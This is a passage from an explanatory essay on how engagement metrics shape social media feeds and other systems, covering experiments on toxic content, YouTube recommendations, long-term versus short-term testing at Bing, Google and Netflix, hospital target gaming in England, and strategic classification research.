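Piccardi and colleagues found that showing users fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though most of the differences were towards less engagement. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports slightly less time spent and fewer likes.

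Another experiment found a clearer harm. One of the researchers describes it in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jesse McCrosky, Mateusz Stalinski and their co-author had 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube install an extension that hid toxic posts and comments from a random group of them for six weeks. The extension counted a text as toxic if software predicted that at least 2 in 10 people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

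An index of engagement fell by 0.054 SD across the three platforms. The effect was strongest on Facebook, where people spent about 9% less time each day and saw and clicked fewer adverts. They made up for some of the lost time by spending more on other sites such as Reddit. The platforms kept supplying as much toxic material to the treated users as to the others, and the extension kept hiding it.

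These figures show how a company could keep toxic posts without wanting them. If it judged a toxicity filter by engagement in an A/B test, it would reject the filter even if users benefited from it. To find out whether users would benefit, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked how much money people would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. The results were mixed, and some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure. Clicks therefore overstated what at least some of those posts were worth to readers. But the mixed results also mean that the fall in engagement on Facebook was not simply a gain for users who had been staying out of morbid curiosity.

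The trade-off between civility and engagement varies in size and even direction across settings. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. Two of the rankings moved up posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of them also moved down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts with ones chosen to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes about them, and the fifth added news from reliable outlets.

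Taken together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, including 1.5 degrees on the thermometer. An effect this small is within the margin of error of the Meta experiments, so the two sets of results are compatible. Daily time spent fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business.

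However, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), and there was no effect on their wellbeing. The added news and the challenges to stereotypes accounted for most of the decline, perhaps because bad news and contrary opinions are unpleasant, or because the new posts displaced ones that people valued. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD with no significant decline in experience, which makes it the best candidate in these experiments for an attainable improvement. The evidence for it is still thin, since the researchers could not statistically distinguish its effect on polarisation from that of the version that did not demote outrage. They could also change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on phones.

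### Do YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers?

Radicalisation on YouTube was a leading example in Thomas and Uminsky's argument. The claim contains four parts:

1. The recommender offers videos more extreme than those a person already watches.
2. People follow these recommendations.
3. Watching the videos changes their views.
4. They would not have found the same videos some other way.

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) reviews research on whether YouTube steers people towards extreme content. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed that YouTube promoted ever more extreme content to maximise engagement. A large audit then showed that a person could reach extremist videos by following recommendations. This supports the claim that YouTube promoted extreme content, but few people may reach those videos this way. In 2019, Ledwich and Zaitsev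 found that the recommender tended to favour mainstream channels over radical or fringe ones.

Later studies in the review are evidence against the second and fourth parts. They found that viewers' own preferences were the main influence on what people watched after 2019, and that people reached extreme videos mainly through subscriptions and links from other websites. Gauthier and colleagues also cite research on YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a person sees mostly one side. Testing the third part requires measuring viewers' opinions before and after they watch, which audits and viewing histories cannot do.

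The claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers could still be partly true. YouTube's recommender has changed over the years, so a finding about the system after 2019 cannot establish what an earlier version did. Recommendations can also influence subscriptions. A viewer may have subscribed to a channel because YouTube once recommended it, and ranking on X led people to follow accounts that they then kept following. Rare effects are also hard to detect. If recommendations radicalised one viewer in 10,000, a study of 5,000 people would probably include nobody affected, but a platform with 100 million viewers would have 10,000 of them.

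The evidence gives little support to the idea that recommendations commonly draw ordinary viewers into extremism, so this is a weak example of harm from engagement ranking.

### The platforms' case

Companies defend ranking by saying that people like the alternative less. In September 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that when people switch to a chronological feed, engagement can fall by up to 50% and satisfaction scores fall sharply. He explained that such a feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers" (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

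Mosseri had an obvious interest in the matter, because Instagram earns money from the time people spend on it and Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Constantin objects that less time on the platform is what the law's supporters want. This is a fair response to the engagement figure, which is also a maximum rather than an average, but it doesn't address the claim about satisfaction. If people who switch really are much less satisfied, then ranking has improved on the starting point for them, and that would matter more than the lost time.

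Independent evidence supports Mosseri's statement about usage better than his statement about satisfaction. Guess and colleagues also found that people used Instagram less with a chronological feed. But Milli's participants only slightly preferred the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed overall. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study using Bluesky, a social network similar to X, in which chronological feeds gave people a positive experience and less contentious content than engagement ranking. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes a test of three feeds in which people with the engagement-based feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other political side.

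None of these studies measured satisfaction on Instagram, where removing ranking may harm a feed of photos and videos from brands more than it would harm a feed of short texts. Instagram could resolve this by publishing its satisfaction scores and how long users had been on the chronological feed when it collected them. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so scores from the first few weeks would partly reflect the disruption of the change.

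### Why a chronological feed is an imperfect comparison

Mosseri's complaint about brands identifies a real weakness of chronological feeds, which is that they favour whoever posts most. Suppose a person follows 10 friends who each post once a day and 5 companies that each post 12 times a day. The companies produce 60 of the day's 70 posts. If the person reads 14 posts, about 2 will be from friends, although friends make up two-thirds of the accounts they follow. A chronological feed is therefore also a proxy for what people want, using recency instead of predicted engagement. Whether an engagement-ranked feed does better or worse than a chronological one is weak evidence of how far either falls short of the best attainable feed.

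Switching to a chronological feed also removes any rules that demote spam or unreliable sources, along with the predictions of clicks and replies. That may be why untrustworthy content increased on Facebook in the Meta experiment. An experiment that compares the two feeds measures the combined effect of the predictions and the other rules, so it could find no net harm even if the engagement part did some harm and the other rules offset it. Testing the engagement part alone would mean keeping those rules and changing only the weights on clicks, replies and time.

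Experiments that switch individual users to a chronological feed cannot remove all the effects of ranking. Earlier recommendations partly determined which accounts those users follow, and the people who write the posts still have a reason to write for the ranked feeds that everyone else uses. Researchers can instead simulate a change for everybody. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses retweet data to simulate switching all users to chronological feeds. The switch lowers engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but raises it in about a third of the months. Users in this model see only accounts that they have retweeted before, so it leaves out any new accounts they might discover.

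New rules may soon provide better evidence. In December 2026, Instagram began letting American teenagers opt out of its algorithm, the first part of Meta's settlement over social media harms (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Australia's opt-out bill had advanced further in the Senate the month before (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation*). Comparing people who opt out with people who don't would be misleading, because those who leave the ranked feed may already be the ones it suits least. If a platform showed the opt-out prompt to a random half of its users first, researchers could compare the two halves, including people who ignored the prompt, and estimate how turning ranking off affects those who opt out.

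## Quick measures and slow outcomes

Thomas and Uminsky's third principle was that metrics overemphasise the short term. One reason is that quick outcomes are much easier to learn from. A click arrives within seconds, and one person can click dozens of times a day, but it takes a year to find out whether that person will still be using the service a year from now. Someone who sees 100 posts a day will have seen 36,500 by then, and the log will record only whether they stayed or left, not which posts affected that decision.

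Online experiments also favour quick outcomes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed on at a workshop. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. The companies care more about quarterly or annual results, but they can't wait that long for every decision, so they extrapolate from short tests. Short tests also over-represent heavy users, because someone who visits once a month may not appear in a one-week test.

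### A change that wins its test and loses users

Suppose a news site shows its usual headlines to 100,000 people and more sensational ones to another 100,000. The figures are invented.

| | Usual headlines | Sensational headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per user per week | 10 | 10.5 |
| Users who leave each week | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Total clicks in the first week | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Users remaining after 52 weeks | 90,113 | 81,187 |
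| Weekly clicks after 52 weeks | 901,000 | 852,000 |
| Total clicks over the year | 49.4 million | 49.4 million |

A one-week test would easily detect the 5% rise in clicks, but probably not the 200 extra people the sensational headlines drive away in that week. People rarely announce that they are leaving, and many users skip a week anyway. If 30% of users skip a given week, the difference in the number of absent users between two identical groups of this size would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 205.

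The site would therefore adopt the sensational headlines. After about 24 weeks, they would get fewer weekly clicks than the usual headlines. By the end of the year, the early gain in clicks would have disappeared, and the site would have about 8,900 fewer users.

### Bing's bug

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts were now more relevant than the search results. Bing's executives had set query share and revenue per search as top long-term goals, so a team judged on short-term versions of these measures would have had a reason to make the search engine worse.

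Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a run of activity that begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to judge the change being tested. Queries per session may fall because people found their answer sooner or because they gave up. Sessions per user is a better guide because satisfied people come back. Bing made it a key part of how it judged experiments.

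For example, a person with 10 sessions a month and 2 queries in each makes 20 queries a month. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If the person then has only 9 sessions a month, the total drops to 19.8, below the original 20.

Kohavi and colleagues inferred that the bug would eventually have driven users away from Bing, but they did not measure such a loss. Sigerson and colleagues cite a later experiment that supports the inference. When Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, users at first put more effort into refining their queries but then "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently".

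### How Google measured ad blindness

Showing more adverts brings in more clicks immediately, but it may also teach people to ignore adverts. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this ads blindness, and the opposite change ads sightedness. Running an experiment for longer did not isolate this learning, because seasons and system updates altered the immediate effect of the adverts by more than people's habits changed. The Google team used a different experiment design to isolate it.

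1. For about three months, one group sees the new advertising and another sees the old.
2. Both groups then see the same advertising. Any difference in how often they click now comes from what they learned earlier.
3. To follow the learning while it happens, the team also shows the new advertising to a fresh group each day, drawn from people who normally see the old version. Comparing this group with the one that has seen the new advertising for weeks reveals how much the longer exposure has changed people's behaviour.

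In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level across ten changes to the advertising system. They found that the quality of the adverts people had already seen or clicked drove these shifts. Quality meant how relevant the advert was and how good a page it led to.

A small drop in users' attention to adverts can cancel the gain from showing more of them. If Google showed 10% more adverts and people clicked at the same rate, clicks would rise by 10%. If the click rate then fell by 12%, clicks would end up about 3% below their original level. Google cut the number of adverts in its mobile search by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited. This is good evidence that a short test can favour too much advertising, although the long-term measure was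 still the company's own success.

### How often do effects reverse?

Two other cases involve the quality of posts and videos. When ranking posts for a random group of users, Facebook dropped some of its usual quality rules, including those against clickbait and pages built mainly to carry adverts. Sigerson and colleagues report that this group was more active after a month, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. A company that decided after a few weeks would have made the wrong choice in both cases.

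Most workshop participants nevertheless thought such reversals were rare, and that published accounts overstate them because they are more interesting. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. The Bing team could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction. This is compatible with the bug, where the main problem was a conflict between measures, because more queries and fewer return visits can both be stable effects of the same change.

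The size of an effect often changes over time, even when its direction does not. At Pinterest, a test of notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

The reassuring evidence has two weaknesses. Two months is much shorter than the two years Facebook's experiment ran, and the long tests are not a representative sample because companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early. The proportion of tests that reverse also understates the risk to a company that launches only the changes that do well at first. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes raise clicks in the first week, and 20 of those eventually lower them. Those 20 are 2% of the changes tested but 20% of the changes launched. Sigerson and colleagues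 report that reversals are more common for changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games and some pricing tests. Content quality matters most here, because a ranking system optimised for engagement will keep promoting clickbait.

### When exposure changes taste

Bing's users would have complained about their results if asked, but a recommender can also lower people's long-term enjoyment while giving them what they most want at every step. Samsun Knight describes a model of this in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. The full model was published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. In it, enjoyment of a style first rises with exposure, as people learn to appreciate it, and then falls as they tire of it. Unlike the two-selves model, this model does not involve a lapse of self-control.

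An invented example illustrates the trap. A listener's enjoyment of any style depends on how familiar it is:

| Familiarity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Each week the service plays one style, which becomes one level more familiar, up to 4. The other style becomes one level less familiar, down to 0. The listener starts with funk at level 2 and hip-hop at level 0. Suppose the service always correctly predicts which style the listener will enjoy more that week, and plays it. It starts with funk, which gives an enjoyment of 8 in the first week, 6 in the second and 4 every week after that. It never plays hip-hop, because that would give only 3.

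Once funk is stale, a service that planned further ahead would play hip-hop for two weeks, giving enjoyment of 3 and then 5. Both styles would then be at level 2, and alternating between them would give 8 and 5, for an average of 6.5 instead of 4. Even playing hip-hop once by mistake would help. Enjoyment would drop by 1 that week, but playing funk the next week would raise it to 6, which is 2 more than before. A one-week test would record only the initial drop.

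This service accounts for how taste works but doesn't look far enough ahead, which Knight calls myopia. Knight's other type of service treats engagement as a reflection of fixed quality. It would value funk at 4 and never correct the mistake, because funk stays at 4 as long as the service keeps playing it. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that this service's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero. The service can also alternate between two poor choices, playing a good item so often that it stays stale and a bad item just often enough to confirm that it is bad.

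Knight finds that a moderate amount of prediction error improves long-run enjoyment, because it gives users a break from their favourites and exposes them to unfamiliar styles. Too much error reduces enjoyment. A service could get the same benefit more reliably by adding variety on purpose.

The model shows that accurate prediction and boredom can occur together, but not that they do on any real service. Knight ran 1,000 simulated trials with no human participants. Knight's suggestion that a modern algorithm might have stopped promoting hip-hop in 1978 is a thought experiment. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) describes recent tests at Spotify with millions of users, in which a new recommender increased discovery of new podcasts by up to 14.3% and listening outside people's habits by up to 5.4%. These tests show that a service can widen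 what people try, but they did not measure whether people had been getting bored.

### Predicting the slow outcome

Companies can reply that they don't need to wait a year if several quick measures together predict the slow one. This prediction is called a surrogate index, and a company can build one from its records.

1. Take past users' short-term measures, S, such as clicks and return visits in one week, and their long-term outcome, Y, such as whether they were still users a year later.
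2. Fit a function h(S) that predicts Y from S.
3. Run a short experiment on a new change and calculate h(S) for everyone in it.
4. Estimate the long-term effect as the average of h(S) with the change minus the average without it.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) states the method's two main assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that among people with the same value of the index, the long-term outcome does not depend on which version they had. All of the change's long-term effect must therefore pass through the short-term measures. The second, comparability, is that short-term and long-term outcomes are related in the same way in the new experiment as in the old data. If the old data come from ordinary records, the method also requires that no unmeasured factor influences both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome.

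The sensational headlines show how this can go wrong. Suppose the site's records show that each extra weekly click goes with a 1-point higher chance of staying for a year, but only because people with more free time both click more and stay longer. The new headlines add half a click a week, so an index based on clicks predicts that 90.6% of users will stay instead of 90.1%. Only 81.2% do. Surrogacy also fails, because the headlines disappoint people and clicks do not measure that. Adding the share of articles that people close within seconds might capture some of the disappointment, which is the reason for using several measures.

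More measures do not fully solve the problem. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change keeps affecting people after the test ends, which breaks the surrogacy assumption by definition. Comparability can fail because people start using the index as a target, which is Goodhart's law applied to a prediction. One workshop participant described a company that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then sends people a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises, but it no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did before.

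The evidence for these indices is mixed. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, estimates of long-term effects from ordinary records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The results from Netflix are better. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes the company's 200 tests as a trial of a surrogate index, and reports 79% precision for launch decisions alongside the 95% agreement. About a fifth of the launches the index recommended would therefore have been mistakes by the two-month standard. Agreement can be higher than precision because most versions in a typical set of tests are not worth launching. For instance, if the index recommended 100 of 1,000 versions, 21 wrong launches and 29 missed ones would give 79% precision and 95% agreement.

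Participants in the workshop preferred to build indices from past long-term experiments where they could, since random assignment removes the influence of things like free time. But an index needs at least as many long experiments as it has components, and few companies have run that many. Chance also creates false links between short-term and long-term effects, because a group that happens to contain keener users will look better on both, even if the change being tested did nothing. One solution is to split each experiment's users in half at random, then measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other.

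In practice, companies often use something simpler. Sigerson and colleagues found that the short-term effect on the metric a company cares about, such as daily users, is often hard to beat as a predictor of the long-term effect. Pinterest's recommender team trains on both a user's immediate action and what the user does afterwards. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that one measure the team uses, "Successful Sessions", correlates significantly with how many days people were active in the previous two weeks. That makes it a plausible signal, but keen users would score highly on both anyway, and two weeks is not very long. The workshop concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking an index.

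Even a perfect forecast would only be as good as the long-term outcome the company chose to predict. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that platforms would choose retention (users coming back) over engagement if they had to, and that low-quality content typically hurts retention. A company that measures retention therefore has a commercial reason to remove clickbait. But the article also notes that sensitive content is often both engaging and good for retention, so measuring retention would not give the company a commercial reason to show less of it.

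## People who change their behaviour to suit the metric

A feed can fill with insulting posts in two ways. People may have written the insults anyway, and the ranking system picks them out because they attract replies. The optimiser is then exploiting a flaw in the metric, which would happen even if nobody outside the company knew how the ranking worked. Or people may write insults because they have noticed that insults reach a large audience. The people the metric measures are then responding to it, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial cause.

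Obermeyer's team could find the flaw in the hospital software's cost label from existing records, because patients had done nothing to raise their scores. But people change their behaviour to suit a metric only after they learn that it matters, so researchers cannot detect that change in older records.

### Hospital targets in England

In 2001 the Department of Health in England began publishing annual star ratings for hospitals and other public health care organisations. Each rating summarised performance on about 50 kinds of target. Managers with poor results faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet central planning, where managers gamed production targets in three well-documented ways.

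- **Ratchet effects:** if planners base next year's target on this year's output, managers have a reason not to do too well. A wise Soviet director, the saying went, would fulfil the plan by 105% but never by 125%.
- **Threshold effects:** people below the target try to reach it, while people above it can let their performance slip.
- **Output distortion:** managers hit the target by neglecting something that nobody measures.

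Fixing either of the first two problems tends to worsen the other. If each hospital's target is based on its own past performance, the best hospitals have something to aim for, but a good year makes their next target harder. A single national target avoids this, but the best hospitals can meet it without trying to improve.

The reported results were impressive, and so was some of the gaming.

| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
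|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients leave the department within 4 hours | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000; the worst reached nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of services had "corrected" response times to under 8 minutes |
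| No patient waits over 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody in England did by March 2003 | Spot checks at 41 hospital trusts found deliberate misreporting at 3 |

Patients reported longer emergency department visits than official figures showed. In 2002–03, official figures showed that 139 of 158 hospital trusts dealt with 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in an independent survey said their visit was that short. Two years later, the official figure was 96% of patients and the survey figure was 77%.

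In the same surveys, the share of patients reporting a short visit rose by 8 percentage points, which suggests that part of the improvement was real. Comparing England with the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings, also suggests that the targets helped. In March 2003, 10% of people on waiting lists in Scotland had waited over a year for admission, compared with 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The London School of Economics quotes the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that targets and terror worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

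Some of the worst harm came from neglecting care that the targets didn't cover. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the true number was probably higher.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. The studies they cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of organisations. The official figures therefore made care look better than it was, and some patients were worse off than before. But the typical emergency patient probably did wait less.

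### Why honest people lose out

Gaming a metric can spread because it puts honest people at a disadvantage. Thomas and Uminsky report that teachers and principals in at least six American states altered pupils' test scores once officials relied on those scores to judge teachers. Suppose a pupil who deserved 60 leaves one class with a false 75. If the next teacher raises the pupil's true level to 65 and reports it honestly, the recorded score falls by 10 points, and that teacher could lose their job.

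The American bank Wells Fargo measured its long-term customer relationships by cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers. Under intense pressure to raise this measure, employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. Pressure from managers was enough to cause the fraud at Wells Fargo and in the schools, so these cases support the premise that people game metrics, but not that AI makes the problem worse.

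A metric can also distort work even when nobody cheats. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer ties pay strongly to performance on a measured task, the employee gains more from each hour spent on it and so spends fewer hours on the others.

For example, suppose a teacher divides 10 hours between tested and untested skills. Spending h hours on either produces 2√h units of learning, so the first hours add the most. The teacher values each unit of learning at 1 and also receives a bonus for each hour spent on tested skills, which represents pay linked to scores. The figures are invented.

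| Bonus per hour | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Tested learning | Untested learning | Total learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 5.86 | 2.38 | 8.24 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 6.14 | 1.51 | 7.65 |

As a teacher's bonus for test scores grows, the scores rise but total learning falls, even though the scores are accurate and the teacher cares about the pupils. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that employers should tie pay less strongly to a measured task when it competes with an important unmeasured one. Bevan and Hood take Holmström and Milgrom's model to show that serious distortion occurs whether employers use a few good measures or a larger number of poor ones.

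The example assumes that the teacher works 10 hours regardless of the bonus. For a teacher who would work only 4 hours without a bonus, split evenly, total learning would start at 5.66. A bonus that brought this teacher up to the last row of the table would benefit pupils, despite the lopsided teaching. Whether paying for a metric helps therefore depends partly on how much effort people would have made without the pay.

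### An applicant who pays to cross a threshold

Computer scientists use the term strategic classification for the problem of people changing their data to get a better decision from a model. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game with two players. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and can change their data, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection is worth −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worthwhile if it costs less than 2. The Jury wants to make the decision that the Contestant's original data deserved.

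Research has linked the number of books in a home to children's success at school. If a school admitted pupils on this basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

Suppose 1,000 homes have between 0 and 199 books, with five homes at each number. Children from homes that originally had at least 100 books will do well at the school, and the others will not. Each extra book costs 0.05. If the school sets its admission threshold at 100 books, a family with 70 can buy 30 more for 1.5 and gain 2 from admission. A family with 60 would have to spend 2, as much as it would gain, so it does not buy the books.

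| Published threshold | Families that buy books | Wrong decisions | Books bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 195 families with 61 to 99 books | 195 | 3,900 |
| 139 | 195 families with 100 to 138 books | 0 | 3,900 |

Raising the threshold to 139 makes every decision correct, because a family with 99 books would now have to buy 40. But families still buy as many useless books as before, and the ones who pay for them are those whose children deserved a place all along.

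The correction also depends on every family facing the same cost. If a book costs wealthier families the equivalent of only 0.02, those with as few as 40 books would gain by buying enough to reach 139. A threshold of 199 would stop them, but it would also shut out families who face the higher cost and have 100 to 159 books.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule when the cost of gaming has a simple structure, such as the price of the extra books. They tested it on spam from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of the spammers' costs were inaccurate and gaming was limited. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard for costs in general, so no known method can solve it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption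 about computation, fast methods cannot always find even a rule that merely beats similar rules.

In this model, every change counts as gaming. Parents who buy books and read them with their child might improve the child's prospects, but the Jury would still want to judge the child by the number of books the family originally owned. Real targets can lead to both gaming and real improvement, as the hospital figures suggest.

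### How readers and posters change a feed

People who post on a platform may not know its ranking rule, but they can see which posts spread. Some pay to influence the ranking directly, and Thomas and Uminsky describe marketplaces for fake reviews and followers. Readers can also distort the metric without meaning to. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) shows this with a model of the following loop.

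1. The platform ranks news items by popularity. Each click counts as 1, and each like or share counts as η (the Greek letter eta).
2. Readers tend to click on items near the top and on items that fit what they already believe.
3. They like or share only items close to their own beliefs, and people with extreme beliefs do this more readily.
4. The new clicks, likes and shares change the ranking that later readers see.

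Raising η increases engagement, but it also moves extreme items up the ranking. Readers' clicks become more polarised, and the items they read are further from the truth on average. Germano and colleagues call this "crowding-out the truth".

Suppose a moderate item and an extreme one each have 100 clicks, but the moderate item has 5 likes and the extreme one has 20. If η is 0, they tie. If η is 5, the extreme item leads by 200 to 125 and moves to the top. If the top position gets 60% of the next 200 clicks, the extreme item will have 220 clicks and the moderate one 180. The extreme item now leads on clicks alone, although the two had equal clicks before the ranking separated them.

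Facebook made a change of this kind in 2018, when it gave more weight to shares and reactions. Germano and colleagues found, using surveys from Italy and the United States, that people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information then became more likely to report extreme positions than people who did not, and more hostile to the other side. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the two groups might have diverged for other reasons. It also conflicts with the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, who found no significant effect on political attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that the three-month experiment was too short, and that changing the feeds of a small share of users misses effects that arise when everyone's feed changes.

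In this model, the news items stay the same and only their order changes. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking also changes what people post. Ranking rewards some messages, and people learn what spreads, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. Experiments that compare individual users cannot detect this change, because both groups see posts that people wrote for ranked feeds.

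Such an experiment could miss much of the increase in hostility. Suppose 10% of posts were hostile before a platform introduced ranking, and 20% are hostile now that people have adapted to it. If 20% of posts in a chronological feed and 25% of those in a ranked feed are now hostile, comparing the two feeds would show a difference of 5 percentage points, but hostility in the ranked feed would be 15 points higher than it was before ranking.

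According to this argument, such experiments could produce small or null results even if the effect is large, but the argument does not establish that the effect is large. Misleading thumbnails spread when YouTube rewarded views, which suggests that posters do adapt. To measure how much they adapt, researchers would have to change the ranking for some whole communities and not others, then compare what their members post.

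### Fitting a model to the behaviour it will cause

If designers can predict how people will respond to a model, they can allow for it in advance. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, propose a way to do this for models that add up weighted pieces of information about a person. (The second author is the economist behind Goodhart's law.)

1. Choose a candidate set of weights.
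2. Work out how each person in the old data would have manipulated their information if they had faced those weights.
3. Calculate the model's errors on the manipulated version of the data.
4. Repeat this for other weights and keep the set that performs best.

Suppose a lender's model adds 2 points to a person's score for each unit of some quantity, and raising that quantity by *a* units costs the person the equivalent of 2*a*² points. The best choice is *a* = 0.5, which adds 1 point and costs 0.5. The lender can correct for this by subtracting 1 point from everyone. Each person then pays 0.5 to get the score they would have had without any manipulation. Anyone who stopped would be worse off, because they would save 0.5 but lose 1 point.

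In this case the cost depends on the absolute size of the change. If it depends on the percentage change instead, people with larger quantities inflate them by more, and the lender has to lower the weight below 2.

The method requires the designer to know the cost of manipulation, and it assumes that each further bit of manipulation costs more than the last. It also needs data from a time when nobody had a reason to manipulate. A designer who skips the correction may not notice the resulting bias. Hennessy and Goodhart find that standard cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back parts of the same data, fails to detect it.

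Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured how hard it is for people to change their behaviour, instead of assuming it. They recruited 1,557 people in Kenya to install an app that recorded how they used their phones. They offered random weekly rewards, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to measure how easily people could change each habit. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. The researchers then offered people money if the app classified them as, say, high earners. Telling people exactly how the app classified them reduced the performance of standard rules by 23%, but that of rules designed to withstand manipulation by only 9.3%.

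Companies more commonly keep their rules secret and retrain their models on new data. Hardt and colleagues warn that secret rules can leak, and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues use a simulation in which manipulation matters a great deal to show how retraining can fail. A standard model had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data, but about 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to 1,491, and retraining again raised it to 4,215. The error was still swinging between high and lower values after 1,000 rounds. A model that anticipated people's responses had an error of about 7.

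The Kenyan experiment is good evidence that the method can work when designers can measure in advance how difficult people find it to change their behaviour. A feed is a harder case because nobody knows how difficult people find it to write angrier posts, and some may enjoy it. The method also needs a trustworthy record of the outcome the model is meant to predict. It could help a platform predict replies accurately despite manipulation, but if replies are a poor measure of what people want, as they seem to be on X, the feed would still promote the wrong posts.

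### Who has a reason to stop the gaming?

Limiting manipulation also requires someone willing to make and enforce rules. In a 2019 essay on private-sector AI, Tom Slee argues that algorithms that sort people stay accurate only if other rules limit how those people may behave. He argues that this makes the algorithm's owner a kind of regulator, but one with little incentive to do the job well. Thomas and Uminsky cite Slee for the broader claim that relying purely on maximising incentives is often incompatible with the best outcomes for a system's intended use.

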